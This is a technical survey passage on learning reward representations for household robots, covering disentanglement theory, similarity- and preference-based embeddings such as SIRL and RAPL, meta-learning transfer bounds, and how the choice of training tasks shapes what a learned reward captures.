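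The designer could multiply the error on spill pixels by more than four, but would have to know that spills matter and which pixels show them. The proxy task was supposed to make this knowledge unnecessary. A larger embedding might have room for both, but it would also contain more irrelevant numbers that the reward could come to depend on, as an overlong feature list does.

Proxy tasks can also fail to capture features that are large and easy to see. In temporal cycle-consistency, a network learns to find matching moments in different videos of the same task, so its embedding tracks progress. Tian, Xu and colleagues (*What Matters to You?*, 2023) tried this on a simulated cleaning robot that had to push an object to a goal without entering an off-limits zone. They trained the network on 500 demonstrations and rewarded the robot for getting closer, in the embedding, to an image of the finished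 task. The reward rose as the object neared the goal, even in videos where the robot entered the off-limits zone.

### Why unlabelled data cannot separate the factors

Besides compression, some designers have hoped for a "disentangled" embedding, in which each number tracks one thing that varies in the scene, such as the mug's height or its distance from the laptop. People could then read, weight or delete these numbers one at a time, as they could with a feature list, without having to write the list. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can guarantee a disentangled embedding from unlabelled data alone.

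The proof constructs a second explanation of the same data. Suppose the mug's height, u, and its distance from the laptop, v, vary independently, and that each follows the same standard bell curve after rescaling. Plotted against each other, they form a round cloud of points. Rotating the cloud by 45 degrees gives two new quantities:

a = (u + v)/√2

b = (v − u)/√2

The rotated cloud looks the same as the original, so a and b are also independent and follow the same bell curve. Together, a and b determine every image that u and v do. The robot's images could therefore come from a world whose basic factors are height and distance, or from one whose basic factors are these two mixtures. An embedding that separates the factors of one world mixes those of the other. More images can't show which world is the real one, because both produce the same images equally often.

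Factors that don't follow a bell curve need two more steps. The proof replaces each factor by its percentile (g), turns the percentile into a point on a bell curve (h), applies a rotation that mixes everything (A), and then undoes the first two steps:

f(z) = g⁻¹(h⁻¹(A · h(g(z))))

The new factors f(z) have the same distribution as the old ones, yet each depends on all of the old ones. Infinitely many rotations do this for any two or more independent continuous factors. A method can still succeed if its built-in biases happen to favour the right explanation for the data, but then the designer has made assumptions about both the model and the data. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, a 2020 follow-up by the same group, adds that real data may have enough structure for a method to succeed this way in practice.

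The theorem is less damaging to reward learning than it sounds, because the mixing function f loses no information, unlike the network that dropped the spill. In the bell-curve example, a person who wants the mug far from the laptop has a reward of 2v. This equals √2·a + √2·b, so the robot can learn it from the mixed factors with a weighted sum, as before. The survey's alignment score also permits any linear translation like this. With other distributions, f is not linear and a weighted sum may not be enough. Mixing also makes the numbers hard to interpret, and nobody can delete "distance to the laptop" from an embedding in which every number contains some of it.

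Locatello and colleagues also tested six existing methods by training more than 12,000 models, with six settings of each method's main parameter and 50 random starting points on each of seven sets of simple images. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and setting together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random starting point. A designer would therefore have to train many networks and pick a good one, but computing the scores requires labels, in several cases for 10,000 images. Using the settings that did best on another data set, according to another score, did at least as well as a random choice only 54.9% of the time. The researchers also found no reliable sign that more disentangled embeddings reduced the data needed for later tasks, although few of their models were well disentangled.

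### Weak labels that restore the factors

Later researchers studied how little extra information would be enough. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) analyses three kinds of weak label: the values of some of the factors, pairs of images that match on a chosen factor, and pairs ranked by which image has more of it. Feature traces, the guided movements from the previous section, supply the third kind.

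*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) needed even less. It proved that, given pairs of images between which some factors change and others stay the same, it is enough to know how many factors changed, without knowing which. Suppose the robot lifts the mug straight up between two video frames, so that u changes and v does not. In the mixed explanation, both a and b change, so a designer who knows that only one factor changed can rule it out.

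The theorem assumes unlimited data, independent continuous factors and images from which the factors can be worked out exactly. The number of changed factors must be fixed. For each factor, there must also be two pairs of images in which it is the only factor unchanged in both. Locatello and colleagues accept that real data may not meet these conditions. They trained over 15,000 models on five data sets, including one of real images of a robot, and recovered the factors reliably while estimating the number of changed factors from the data.

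Successive video frames often provide such pairs without extra effort, so this removes almost all the work. However, the method finds whichever factors vary in the footage, whether or not anyone cares about them. It would assign a number to the lighting but not to a laptop that stayed in one place throughout filming. The survey is more pessimistic about unsupervised methods in general, and attributes most matches between their factors and human concepts to spurious correlations.

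### Asking people which motions are alike

A designer can also choose a proxy task for people to do. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) show a person three robot motions and ask which two are most similar. If two motions pass a laptop on opposite sides and the third goes over it, someone thinking about spills will probably pair the first two, even though their joint angles are very different. The person doesn't need to be able to name the feature behind that choice.

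The network learns to place similar motions close together. If d is the squared distance between two embeddings, P and Q are the chosen pair and N is the odd one out, each answer contributes:

L = max(d(P, Q) − d(P, N) + α, 0) + max(d(Q, P) − d(Q, N) + α, 0)

The designer sets the margin α, which is how much farther the odd one out must be from each of the other two than they are from each other. Suppose α = 0.5 and the untrained network puts the two safe routes 0.9 apart and the risky route 0.4 from one and 1.0 from the other. The loss is 1.0 + 0.4 = 1.4. If training then brings the safe routes to within 0.1 of each other and moves the risky one to distances of 1.2 and 1.3 from them, the loss is zero.

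Similarity questions have an advantage over preference questions because the answers should not depend on what the person currently wants. Bobu and colleagues describe someone who normally wants the mug far from the laptop, but wants it close when it holds only a shot of espresso, to keep the rest of the table clear. These are opposite rewards that use the same feature, the distance between mug and laptop, so one embedding can serve both.

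In simulation, the researchers tested the method on a small grid world and on a robot arm whose motions consisted of 2,037 numbers each. A program answered between 100 and 1,000 similarity questions using four hidden features, which for the arm were much like the four in the coffee scene. They compared the result with four alternatives:

- a variational autoencoder, which learns by reconstruction;
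- a network trained on one simulated person's preferences;
- a network trained on the preferences of 10 or 50 simulated people;
- a network with random weights.

The networks trained on preferences received as many answers as the one trained on similarity. With 1,000 answers, similarity training gave the best predictions of the hidden features and of new preferences in both the grid world and the arm world. With only 100, it was no better than random on the arm. Reconstruction did about as well as the other alternatives in the grid world but far worse on the arm, where training on it before the similarity questions also hurt performance. The random network often beat the networks trained on preferences, which had probably picked up spurious correlations. Splitting the answers among 50 people left too few for each person, which is a problem with the choice of training tasks.

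Ten people, most with technical backgrounds, then answered 100 similarity questions each about the arm. At ten seconds per question, that would take about 17 minutes. The network trained on their pooled answers predicted the two relevant features twice as well as a random network, and rewards built on it were more accurate. It worked almost as well for a person whose answers had been left out of the pool, so one group's answers could serve many later users. But the improvement was much smaller than in simulation. Some participants found it hard to weigh one feature against the other when both differed, and the flat screen made some motions look more alike than they were. The researchers had also told everyone which two features mattered, so the study doesn't show that similarity questions can reveal a feature nobody has thought of.

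The survey used this simulated arm data to compare supervised and unsupervised embeddings by its alignment score. Only embeddings trained on enough similarity answers scored better than the raw observations. The score includes a penalty of 0.0001 for each number in the representation, or about 0.2 for all 2,037 raw numbers, so the raw observations may have scored worse partly because of their size and not because they lacked information. The gain of up to 60% mentioned in the first section came from an embedding trained on both human task data and self-supervised tasks. Self-supervision may therefore work better as a supplement to human answers than as a replacement. Bobu and colleagues also suggest this in the SIRL paper, despite their poor results with the autoencoder.

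### Using choices that people make anyway

Answering 100 questions about similarity is tedious and doesn't accomplish the user's actual task. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025) looked for a way to get the same kind of data without a separate task. They asked 25 people to design signals for a small wheeled robot that finds lost objects, such as a sound and a head movement to show that it is searching. Participants could browse up to 100 options at a time from a collection of 5,192 videos, 867 sounds and 2,125 head movements, and try out any that looked promising.

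The researchers treated the options each person tried as one group and those the person ignored as another. They drew two options from one group and one from the other, and trained a network on these triplets with SIRL's loss. A different set of 42 people then ranked robot signals to compare the resulting features with self-supervised ones. The new features did better on versions of the survey's four requirements: they held more of the relevant information, needed fewer answers from each user, used fewer dimensions and looked easier to explain.

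This removes the proxy task for users, because the data are a by-product of something they wanted to do. The loss pulls together all the options one person ignored, which relies on the crude assumption that those options are similar. The person may have ignored one sound because it was too loud and another because it was too sad, and may not have noticed an option far down the list. Averaging over many people and searches presumably cancels out some of this noise. The approach also requires a large collection of behaviours that are all safe to try, which is easier to arrange for sounds than for routes for carrying hot coffee.

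### Spending preferences on the representation

Tian and colleagues start from a network that already recognises images and use people's preferences to adjust its embedding. Their method, RAPL, has a person rank three videos of a robot from best to worst. It treats the ranking as a statement about similarity, in which the best video, i, is more like the second, j, than the third, k:

P(i is closer to j than to k) = exp(−d(i, j)) / [exp(−d(i, j)) + exp(−d(i, k))]

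This is the Bradley–Terry model with distances in place of rewards. If d is 0.5 for the first pair and 1.5 for the second, the probability is 73%. Training adjusts the embedding to make the observed rankings as probable as possible. The distance comes from optimal transport, which matches the frames of two videos so that the total distance between matched frames is smallest. The reward uses the same matching, and gives each moment of the robot's motion a higher score the closer it is, in the adjusted embedding, to the matching moments of a demonstration the person likes. All the rankings are therefore used to train the representation, and the demonstrations supply the rest of the reward.

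In the 2023 simulations, RAPL learned from 150 triplets that a program ranked according to a known true reward. A robot arm had to push two objects to a goal together instead of one at a time. With RAPL, it succeeded in about 70% of attempts, roughly as often as an arm trained on the true reward. With networks pretrained by masked reconstruction, time-contrastive learning, image classification or temporal cycle-consistency, it succeeded in about 10% at most, even though they used the same matching method and demonstrations. RAPL's reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the true reward, compared with −0.10 for masked reconstruction. Further training on images of the task raised the correlation for masked reconstruction to 0.19, so training on the right scene helped, but much less than training on the ranked triplets.

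A network that learned the reward directly from the same 150 rankings also failed, although its correlation was higher, at 0.38. Doubling the rankings to 300 improved it somewhat, but RAPL still did 75% better with half the data. With 25 rankings, RAPL's success rate fell to 45%. Its embedding also transferred to a different model of robot arm without retraining. In all these tests the arm received the objects' exact positions as well as the learned reward, so the tests evaluated the reward and not the ability to act from images.

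In *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) used real robots and real human rankings. Collecting 200 rankings for one task takes about a day. They trained RAPL on 20 per task, used the learned reward to generate 200 artificial rankings, and retrained the robot on those. The robot had to pick up a cup by the handle, place a fork in a bowl without touching the tines, and lift a bag of chips by its edges. The table gives the share of 15 test situations in which the robot behaved as the user wanted.

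| Source of the rankings used for retraining | Human rankings | Cup | Fork | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | None | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| People | 100 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| RAPL | 20 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Reward learned directly | 20 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Reward learned directly | 60 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Temporal cycle-consistency | None | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Time-contrastive learning | None | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
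| Masked reconstruction | None | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

RAPL with 20 human rankings and retraining on 100 both averaged 0.67 over the three tasks. A difference of 0.1 is only one or two attempts, so the order of the closer results means little. RAPL's advantage over the self-supervised embeddings is clearest for the cup and the fork. For the chips, temporal cycle-consistency came close to RAPL without using any rankings.

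RAPL gives up the main advantage of similarity questions. Its triplets come from one person's preferences, so nothing in training makes its embedding keep features that this person doesn't care about. An embedding trained for someone who ignores the laptop might be useless to someone who cares about it. Tian and colleagues did not test the embedding on a second person with different preferences, but preference-trained networks did poorly in the SIRL simulations, which is a reason to expect that it would transfer poorly.

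Newer work has not settled how much people should shape the representation. Unlike RAPL, *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) keeps preference labels out of the representation, on the grounds that they are scarce and noisy once robots are in use. It trains an encoder separately, then learns one reward for each group of similar users, pooling their feedback. This protects the embedding from careless answers, but someone must then ensure by other means that it contains what those users care about.

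### Who does the work, and how a bad choice shows

With purely self-supervised tasks, the user answers no questions about the representation, but, as Bobu and Peng argued, the work shifts to the designer. Besides devising the task, the designer has to choose which alterations to use in contrastive learning, the size of the embedding, and a way to pick the best of many trained networks. The evidence from the robot arms suggests that this doesn't reliably give the same result as asking the user.

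Similarity questions shift the work to the people who answer them. If 1,000 answers train an embedding that 10,000 households can use, that is one answer for every ten households, and each owner then needs fewer comparisons to teach a reward. RAPL reduces the number of rankings a single user has to give from 100 to 20, at least on these three tasks, but its designers still had to supply suitable demonstrations.

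A badly chosen proxy task is hard to detect from the training results, because the network may still do the task very well. The reconstruction error was tiny even though the spill was missing. Bobu and Peng describe a common check in which a designer trains several identical networks and treats disagreement between them as a warning that the robot has met something unfamiliar. This check would not catch the spill either, since networks trained on the same proxy task are likely to drop the same things and would all represent the table as clean.

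Comparing the embedding with that of an untrained network is more informative. If rewards built on the random network are just as accurate, the proxy task has contributed nothing useful, as often happened with preference training in the SIRL simulations. Another sign of a poor embedding is a reward that stops improving as the person adds comparisons but still gets some of them wrong. A designer can also map which parts of an image influence the embedding. When Tian and colleagues did this, the network that had learned a reward directly from 150 rankings responded to the robot's arm and the background, while RAPL's responded mainly to the objects and the goal.

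The most direct test is to change one thing in a scene and see whether the embedding changes. Comparing photographs of the same table with and without the spill would reveal the fault, but a designer would have to think of spills first to take them. When people rank videos or judge their similarity, their answers can reveal that spills matter even if nobody thought of spills beforehand, as long as some of the videos contain one.

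## Choosing the training tasks

A representation can also be learned from tasks that people actually want done. A robot that has carried soup in one home, books in another and paint in a third may have learned what usually matters when carrying things around a house. A new owner may then need to give it only a few comparisons. But someone must first choose which homes, loads and owners to include in the training.

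### Learning what many tasks have in common

In multi-task learning, a shared network h turns each observation x into a representation, and a small function f_j for each task j turns that representation into a reward, f_j(h(x)). Training fits h and all the f_j together. For a new task, the designer freezes h, and the robot learns only a new f from the owner's feedback.

Meta-learning looks for a starting point from which a little feedback goes a long way. A popular method, model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), has two levels, which Mehta, Deleu and colleagues (2020), in *Curriculum in Gradient-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, write in roughly this form:

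Inner level: θ′ᵢ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ), using a few examples from task i

Outer level: choose θ to minimise Σ Lᵢ(θ′ᵢ), using other examples from the same tasks

Here θ denotes all the network's parameters, Lᵢ its loss on task i, and α the learning step size. The inner level simulates adapting to a new owner, and the outer level adjusts the initial parameters so that the network performs well after adapting.

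Suppose the robot has to learn only the weight on exposure. Its loss is half the squared distance from the owner's true weight, and α is 0.5, so one step halves the distance. The two training owners have weights of −1 and −3. From a starting point of 0, one step leaves errors of 0.5 and 1.5. From −2, the best starting point, it leaves an error of 0.5 for both. This starting point suits people who resemble the training owners. A new owner with a weight of −2.4 gets a weight that is only 0.2 off after one step. But for an owner who wants a small espresso kept close to the laptop, with a weight of +1, one step leads to −0.5, which still has the wrong sign.

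*Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) applies this scheme to inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers a reward from demonstrations. Here θ is the parameters of a reward network. The inner level adapts θ by taking a few steps on a few demonstrations of one task, and the outer level measures how probable other demonstrations of that task are under the adapted reward. The starting θ therefore acts as a prior that summarizes what people in the training tasks tended to want.

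### A reward learned on one task

Learning from several tasks can also correct a fault that doesn't show up in a single task. *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward* (Glazer, Navon et al., 2024) splits the reward into two parts. A designer writes the first part, which covers the task itself, such as closing a drawer. The system learns the second part, called the common-sense reward, from demonstrations. This part covers how a robot should behave whatever the task.

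The tests used a simulated robot arm and two very simple kinds of common sense: moving at a target speed of 0.8, and keeping the total size of the motor commands near 3. The experts were programs trained on the true reward. The system trained a reward and an arm together. It adjusted the reward to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the arm's, and adjusted the arm's behaviour to score well on that reward.

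With 60,000 demonstrations of one task, the arm learned to move as the expert did. But when Glazer and colleagues trained a new arm from scratch on the finished reward, with the same task and target, it did not learn the desired behaviour. For speed, the learned reward correlated with the true one at only 0.18. This is probably because training only required the reward to correct the mistakes the first arm was making at the time, so the finished reward contained little about mistakes that arm no longer made.

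Demonstrations with five different targets, such as five positions of the drawer, produced a reward that worked for new targets of the same task. New arms reached 82% to 93% of the target speed on these targets, but only 20% to 50% on other tasks. In a later test, an arm with no common-sense reward reached 40%, so the learned reward may have contributed nothing outside its own task.

In the final experiment, the system learned one common-sense reward from six tasks with five targets each. The researchers then used it to train new arms on a task it had never seen:

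| Reward for the new arm | Speed (target 0.8) | Success at the task | Command size (target 3) | Success at the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward and true common-sense reward | 0.81 | 100% | 2.95 | 100% |
| Task reward only | 0.32 | 100% | 1.57 | 100% |
| Whole reward learned from demonstrations | 0.11 | 67.5% | 1.30 | 63.5% |
| Task reward and learned common-sense reward | 0.69 | 98.9% | 2.75 | 99.9% |

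The learned common-sense reward closed about three quarters of the gap in speed and 86% of the gap in command size. Its correlation with the true reward rose to 0.88 for speed and 0.81 for command size.

This is good evidence that variety across tasks removes accidental patterns, but the example is easy. Speed and command size matter in the same way in every task, whereas carrying something over a laptop matters if it is coffee but hardly at all if it is a book. The designer also had to supply a correct task reward for every task. When the system had to learn the whole reward, it did badly, even though it also received demonstrations of the test task. The 10,000 demonstrations per task are also far more than any household would give.

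### What the training tasks can save

Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, proved a bound on how well a system can do on a new task after learning a shared representation from others. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the error is at most:

(1/ν) × √[(C(H) + t·C(F)) / (n·t)] + √[C(F)/m]

The error is the gap between the system's predictions on the new task and the best possible ones. The other quantities are:

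- t, the number of training tasks, and n, the number of examples of each;
- m, the number of examples of the new task;
- C(H), the complexity of the shared representation, which is large for a big network;
- C(F), the complexity of the small function that each task adds, such as three weights;
- ν, the diversity of the training tasks, measured against the new tasks the system should handle.

The first term is the error due to a faulty representation, and the second is the error due to limited feedback from the new owner. Only C(F) appears in the second term, so with enough training data, the owner only has to supply enough feedback to learn three weights, not a whole network.

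ν is defined so that, for any representation the system might have learned instead of the true one, the loss on the new task that suits it worst is at most 1/ν times its average loss on the training tasks, plus a small allowance for error. Ignoring that allowance, a representation with an average training loss of 0.01 could have a loss of up to 0.1 on a new task if ν is 0.1. If ν is 1, its loss on any new task would be at most 0.01.

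For the linear case, Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, obtained a bound that is easy to put numbers into. In the same notation, and again without constants and logarithms, the expected squared error is at most about:

σ² × [k·d / (c·n·t) + k/m]

Here σ² is the variance of the noise in the feedback, d is the number of raw measurements, k is the number of combinations of them that matter, and c is how well the inputs in training cover those of the new task. Suppose the coffee robot takes 100 measurements, of which three combinations matter, and trains on 50 tasks with 1,000 examples each. Let c be 1, and suppose a new owner gives 30 examples. The first term is 0.006 and the second is 0.1. Learning from those 30 examples alone gives about d/m, or 3.3, and the owner would need to give 1,000 examples to bring that down to 0.1.

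The training tasks thus save each owner about 970 examples, but preparing them took 50,000, so they reduce the total effort only after about 52 owners have used the robot. Until then, meta-learning has mostly moved the work to the people who supplied the training data.

Both results assume that one representation suits both the training tasks and the new task, and that the system can learn it. Tripuraneni and colleagues also assume that the observations in every task come from the same distribution, as if all owners lived in similar homes. Du and colleagues relax this assumption in the linear case, but their result then includes the factor c.

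### A laptop that no training task gives weight to

In one example, the reward has three features: the length of the route, the tilt of the load, and exposure. Half of the training tasks involve carrying books, with weights of (−1, 0, 0). The other half involve carrying soup, with weights of (−1, −2, 0). Some of the homes contain laptops, but nobody in those homes minds what is carried over the laptops.

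In the linear case, the diversity ν depends on how widely the tasks' weights spread. To measure this, multiply each pair of weights within a task and average over the tasks:

| | Length | Tilt | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Length** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Tilt** | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| **Exposure** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The eigenvalues of this table, 2.62, 0.38 and 0, measure the spread along three perpendicular directions. Up to a constant factor, ν is the smallest eigenvalue, so ν is zero, 1/ν is infinite, and the bound guarantees nothing.

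A representation of two numbers, length and tilt, fits all the training tasks perfectly. A mixture of the two would fit equally well, but neither representation captures exposure. Suppose the robot must then learn the coffee drinker's reward, which has weights of (−1, 0, −2). Two routes are each 1.5 long and keep the mug level. One goes round the laptop and has a true reward of −1.5, while the other goes over it and has a true reward of −3.5. Both have the same representation, so the robot must give them the same score. If the owner rates both routes, the robot does best by scoring each at −2.5, which is 1 too low for the safe route and 1 too high for the risky one. If the owner compares them, the noisily rational model with the true weights predicts that the owner will choose the safe route 88% of the time, while the robot predicts 50% under any weights it could learn.

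Ten thousand answers would shrink the second term of the bound to almost nothing but would not reduce this error. A larger representation would not reliably fix it either. A network with room for a third number could use it to store exposure, the brightness of a lamp or anything else, because it would fit the training tasks equally well in each case. As Tripuraneni and colleagues point out, there is no way to tell the missing component from a spurious one using the training data.

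The designer could unfreeze the representation and retrain it on the new owner's feedback. But the robot would then be learning from its 100 raw measurements again, and the representation would no longer save the owner much feedback. A network that had already learned to recognise laptops from other images might avoid this problem, but then the missing direction would have come from someone else's training data.

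Du and colleagues state two separate conditions. The observations must vary in every direction that matters for the new task, and the weights of the training tasks must also cover every direction. Training homes without laptops fail the first condition. Adding laptops is not enough, because if nobody in those homes cares about them, the homes fail the second condition.

A few relevant tasks make a large difference, but learning from rare ones takes much more data. If a third of the tasks have the coffee drinker's weights, the smallest eigenvalue rises from 0 to 0.21. If only one task in a hundred has those weights, and books and soup share the rest equally, the eigenvalue is 0.04. The designer would then need nearly 30 times as much training data to get the same guarantee from the first bound.

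### Automatic task proposals

Someone has to think of including owners who protect their laptops. Gupta, Eysenbach and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Meta-Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, observed that meta-learning "shifts the human burden from algorithm to task design", four years before Bobu and Peng made a similar point about representations. They tried to remove that burden by having the robot invent its own tasks, in three steps:

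1. The robot draws a random label, for example a number from 1 to 20, and acts in a way that depends on it. A second network, the discriminator, looks at the situations the robot reaches and guesses the label. Training rewards the robot when the guess is right, so each label comes to stand for a distinct kind of behaviour.
2. Each label becomes a task. Its reward in any situation is the logarithm of the probability that the discriminator gives to that label. A probability of 0.9 gives a reward of −0.1, and a probability of 0.05 gives −3.0.
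3. The robot practises on these tasks with MAML, so that it can later learn a new task quickly.

Gupta and colleagues also proved that an idealised version of this procedure minimises worst-case regret. Regret here is the reward a learner loses compared with the best learner for the actual mix of tasks.

Suppose an owner wants the mug in one of two cupboards, and the robot can find out which only by trying, with no memory of failed attempts. If the designer knows that 90% of owners want the left-hand cupboard, the robot should try it 75% of the time, because the ideal frequencies are proportional to the square roots of the probabilities. This takes 0.9/0.75 + 0.1/0.25 = 1.6 attempts on average, but it would take four if every owner wanted the right-hand cupboard. Trying both equally often takes an average of two attempts whatever the owners want, which is the best guarantee a designer can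 get without knowing their preferences. The proof shows more generally that, without knowledge of the tasks, the robot should practise on all possible goals equally.

The result assumes that the robot's actions have fully predictable effects and that the environment behaves the same way in training and in use. It also assumes that every task consists of reaching one particular final situation or reproducing one particular sequence of movements, with no reward for coming close. The proof covers only learners that, like the robot with the cupboards, keep no record of what they have tried before the first success.

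Even where the conditions hold, an optimal method can be very slow. With 10,000 possible places for the mug, equal practice leads to an average of 10,000 attempts. A designer who knew that owners only ever choose among 20 shelves could reduce that to 20, a factor of 500. The automatic method works without this knowledge of what people want.

The method did better in tests than the worst case suggests. Gupta and colleagues tried it on a point moving in a plane and on two simulated walking robots, with 20 new tasks each. It sped up learning compared with starting from scratch in all three settings. In two settings it eventually matched training on hand-designed tasks, but hand-designed tasks worked better for the most complex robot. Badly chosen hand-designed tasks often did worse than automatic ones. However, the new tasks were to reach a position or run at a given speed. A robot learning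 to behave in distinguishable ways varies its position and speed, so automatic tasks are likely to cover both.

Invented tasks are less likely to cover a wish such as keeping coffee away from a laptop. A discriminator could separate routes by any visible difference, so an invented task could just as easily reward passing over the laptop as avoiding it. Jabri, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Curricula for Visual Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, extended the approach to camera images by updating the tasks as the robot's behaviour changed. They note that the resulting tasks are "in no way guaranteed to align with test task distributions". They also found that training first on the invented tasks made later training on tasks specified by people more efficient. This reduces the work of task design, but people still have to specify some tasks.

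In both studies, a person also supplied a reward function for each new task. The robot had learned to pursue a reward quickly, so it needed less trial and error, but its owner's wishes were as hard to specify as before.

### How wide a range to train on

A designer who can't predict what owners will want may want to train on every possible task. Mehta and colleagues tested the effect of the range of training tasks in a simple setting, where a point has to reach a goal on a plane. They trained MAML on goals drawn from squares of different sizes, then tested it on goals with coordinates from −2 to 2.

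| Range of each training coordinate | Training runs that converged |
|---|---|
| −0.3 to 0.3 | 3 of 5 |
| −0.5 to 0.5 (the standard setting) | 5 of 5 |
| −1 to 1 | 2 of 5 |
| −2 to 2 (the whole test range) | 1 of 5 |

The standard setting also generalised reasonably well, while training on the whole test range did not. Each setting had only five runs, and this instability may be specific to MAML. Still, the choice of training range, which looked like a technical detail, decided whether the method worked. The standard range had come with the benchmark, and the researchers knew of no earlier study that had varied it.

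There is also a theoretical reason to be cautious about very wide ranges. If the tasks spread weights of total size 1 evenly over 30 directions instead of three, each direction gets a thirtieth instead of a third. By the first bound, the designer would then need 100 times as much training data for the same guarantee, and most of it would concern things that no owner cares about.

Recent evidence from simulated and real signals also supports this. Myren, Parikh and Klein (2026), in *Meta-Learning to Address Data Shift in Time Series Classification*, trained networks to tell whether a short recording contains an earthquake. They made 243 tasks by varying a simulator's settings and set aside 102 for testing. They compared drawing training tasks at random from the rest with a scheme that deliberately increased variety. With the simulated tasks, the scheme gave the networks more training on tasks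 unlike those in the test, and accuracy was lower than with random drawing. With 35 tasks made from real earthquake recordings, the same scheme happened to favour tasks more similar to the test, and accuracy was higher.

Myren and colleagues conclude that training tasks' similarity to the test tasks matters more than diversity for its own sake. Their evidence comes from one kind of problem, two related algorithms, fairly small networks and, in effect, two comparisons. They also didn't vary the number of training tasks. But the conclusion fits the theory, because ν measures how well the training tasks cover the new tasks, not how varied they are. Adding a thousand book-carrying tasks would therefore not help the coffee drinker.

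A poor match can be worse than no transfer. On the real recordings, with plenty of data for each task, networks trained from scratch on a single test task beat those first trained on the simulated tasks.

This brings back part of the original problem. The designer must already know roughly what owners will ask for and what they will object to in order to choose training tasks that resemble those in use.

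Some methods adjust the range automatically, within limits that a person sets. Mehta and colleagues trained a second system to pick out tasks on which a learning step visibly changed the robot's behaviour. This made training more stable in general, though not in every test. Wang, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fast Adaptation from Adversarially Explicit Task Distribution Generation*, use an adversary that makes difficult tasks more frequent while the learner tries to cope:

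min over θ, max over p, of the expected loss on tasks drawn from p, subject to D(p₀ ‖ p) ≤ δ

The designer supplies p₀, the initial task distribution, and δ, the maximum Kullback–Leibler divergence allowed between p₀ and the adversary's distribution. If 10% of the initial tasks are difficult and δ = 0.1, using natural logarithms, the adversary can raise their share to about 28%. The adversary can vary only the quantities that the designer used to describe tasks. If those are the size of the kitchen and the weight of the load, it can't create a task in which the owner cares about a laptop.

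### Formats that training never used

Training can also leave behaviour undetermined when only the presentation of a task changes. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR*, studied models that answer questions about images and are rewarded by a program that checks their answers. The program accepts an answer only if it is correct and in the format specified in the instruction.

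Their proof compares two models. In training, every instruction uses one of a few known formats, and both models answer every question correctly in the right format. In use, some instructions request a new format that the old ones cannot satisfy. The first model follows the new instruction. The second gives the same correct answer in an old format and gets the lowest reward. If the new format makes up a share m_B of use, and Δ is the difference between the highest and lowest reward, then the two models differ by:

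m_B × Δ

If rewards range from 0 to 1 and 10% of cases use a new format, the first model scores 1.0 on average and the second 0.9. Their training rewards are identical, so the designer could not tell which model they have from any amount of further training data in the old formats.

The theorem assumes that the system could learn either model, and proves only that the training reward does not favour one over the other, so it doesn't predict which one training will produce. In practice, other influences, such as what the system learned beforehand, may favour the better one.

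Tang and colleagues' measurements suggest that these influences are not always enough. They rephrased the instructions of seven tests without changing their meaning. After ordinary training, the rephrasing lowered one model's scores by an average of 2.9 percentage points and a newer model's by 1.3. Before this training, it had not lowered either model's average score. Training with five instruction templates instead of one reduced the losses to 1.1 and 0.9 points. Their own method, which also changed the reward and searched for troublesome wordings, reduced them to 0.1 and 0.5. Their tests of the method's separate parts did not establish that either addition was necessary once training used several templates.

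These losses are modest, and the rewards came from a program instead of people's judgements. But the argument applies to any training that scores a system only on its training cases, including language model training, where the cases are the chosen prompts and environments. For example, if no training home had a laptop, two coffee robots could behave identically throughout training and then differently in a home that has one.

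### Choosing tasks and writing down the assumptions

A designer might start with the tasks and situations that owners will probably bring, and for each one ask how two owners might want it done differently. For carrying drinks, they might differ over speed, spills, noise, and what the mug passes over. Each of these should vary across the training homes, and somebody should care about it in some of the tasks. People who have done the job, such as carers or waiters, may think of differences that an engineer would miss. The designer can then weight the tasks by how often they will occur, giving extra weight to rare ones where a mistake would be serious.

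Measuring how widely the learned weights spread across the training tasks is a misleading check on the tasks' diversity. In the example with books and soup, the learned representation has only two dimensions, with eigenvalues of 2.62 and 0.38, so the tasks appear diverse enough. The zero eigenvalue appears only in a table that includes exposure, which the designer can't draw up without having thought of exposure.

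Leaving out whole tasks is more informative than leaving out some examples of every task. The designer could remove all the homes whose owners protect their electronics, train on the rest, and count how many comparisons those owners must then give before the robot learns their rewards accurately. If it never does, the remaining tasks do not cover what these owners care about. Repeating this for other groups gives a rough idea of the effect of overlooking a group. The test should also follow Glazer and colleagues in training a new robot from scratch on the learned reward, because the original robot's good behaviour is poor evidence that the reward is accurate.

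The assumptions behind the choice will be hard to reconstruct later unless someone writes them down. A record for the coffee robot might look like this:

| What to record | Possible entry | What would show that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks included, with their shares | Books 50%, soup 50% | Owners ask for other tasks, such as carrying coffee |
| What varied between homes | Table height, size of load, presence of a laptop | Feedback on some new homes stops improving the reward |
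| What owners minded about | Length of route, tilt of load | Owners correct routes that the robot scores as equally good |
| What never changed | One gripper, one style of instruction | Performance drops when someone rewords an instruction |
| Who set the limits of any automatic method | An engineer, from the sizes of 50 kitchens | The hardest generated tasks are easier than real ones |

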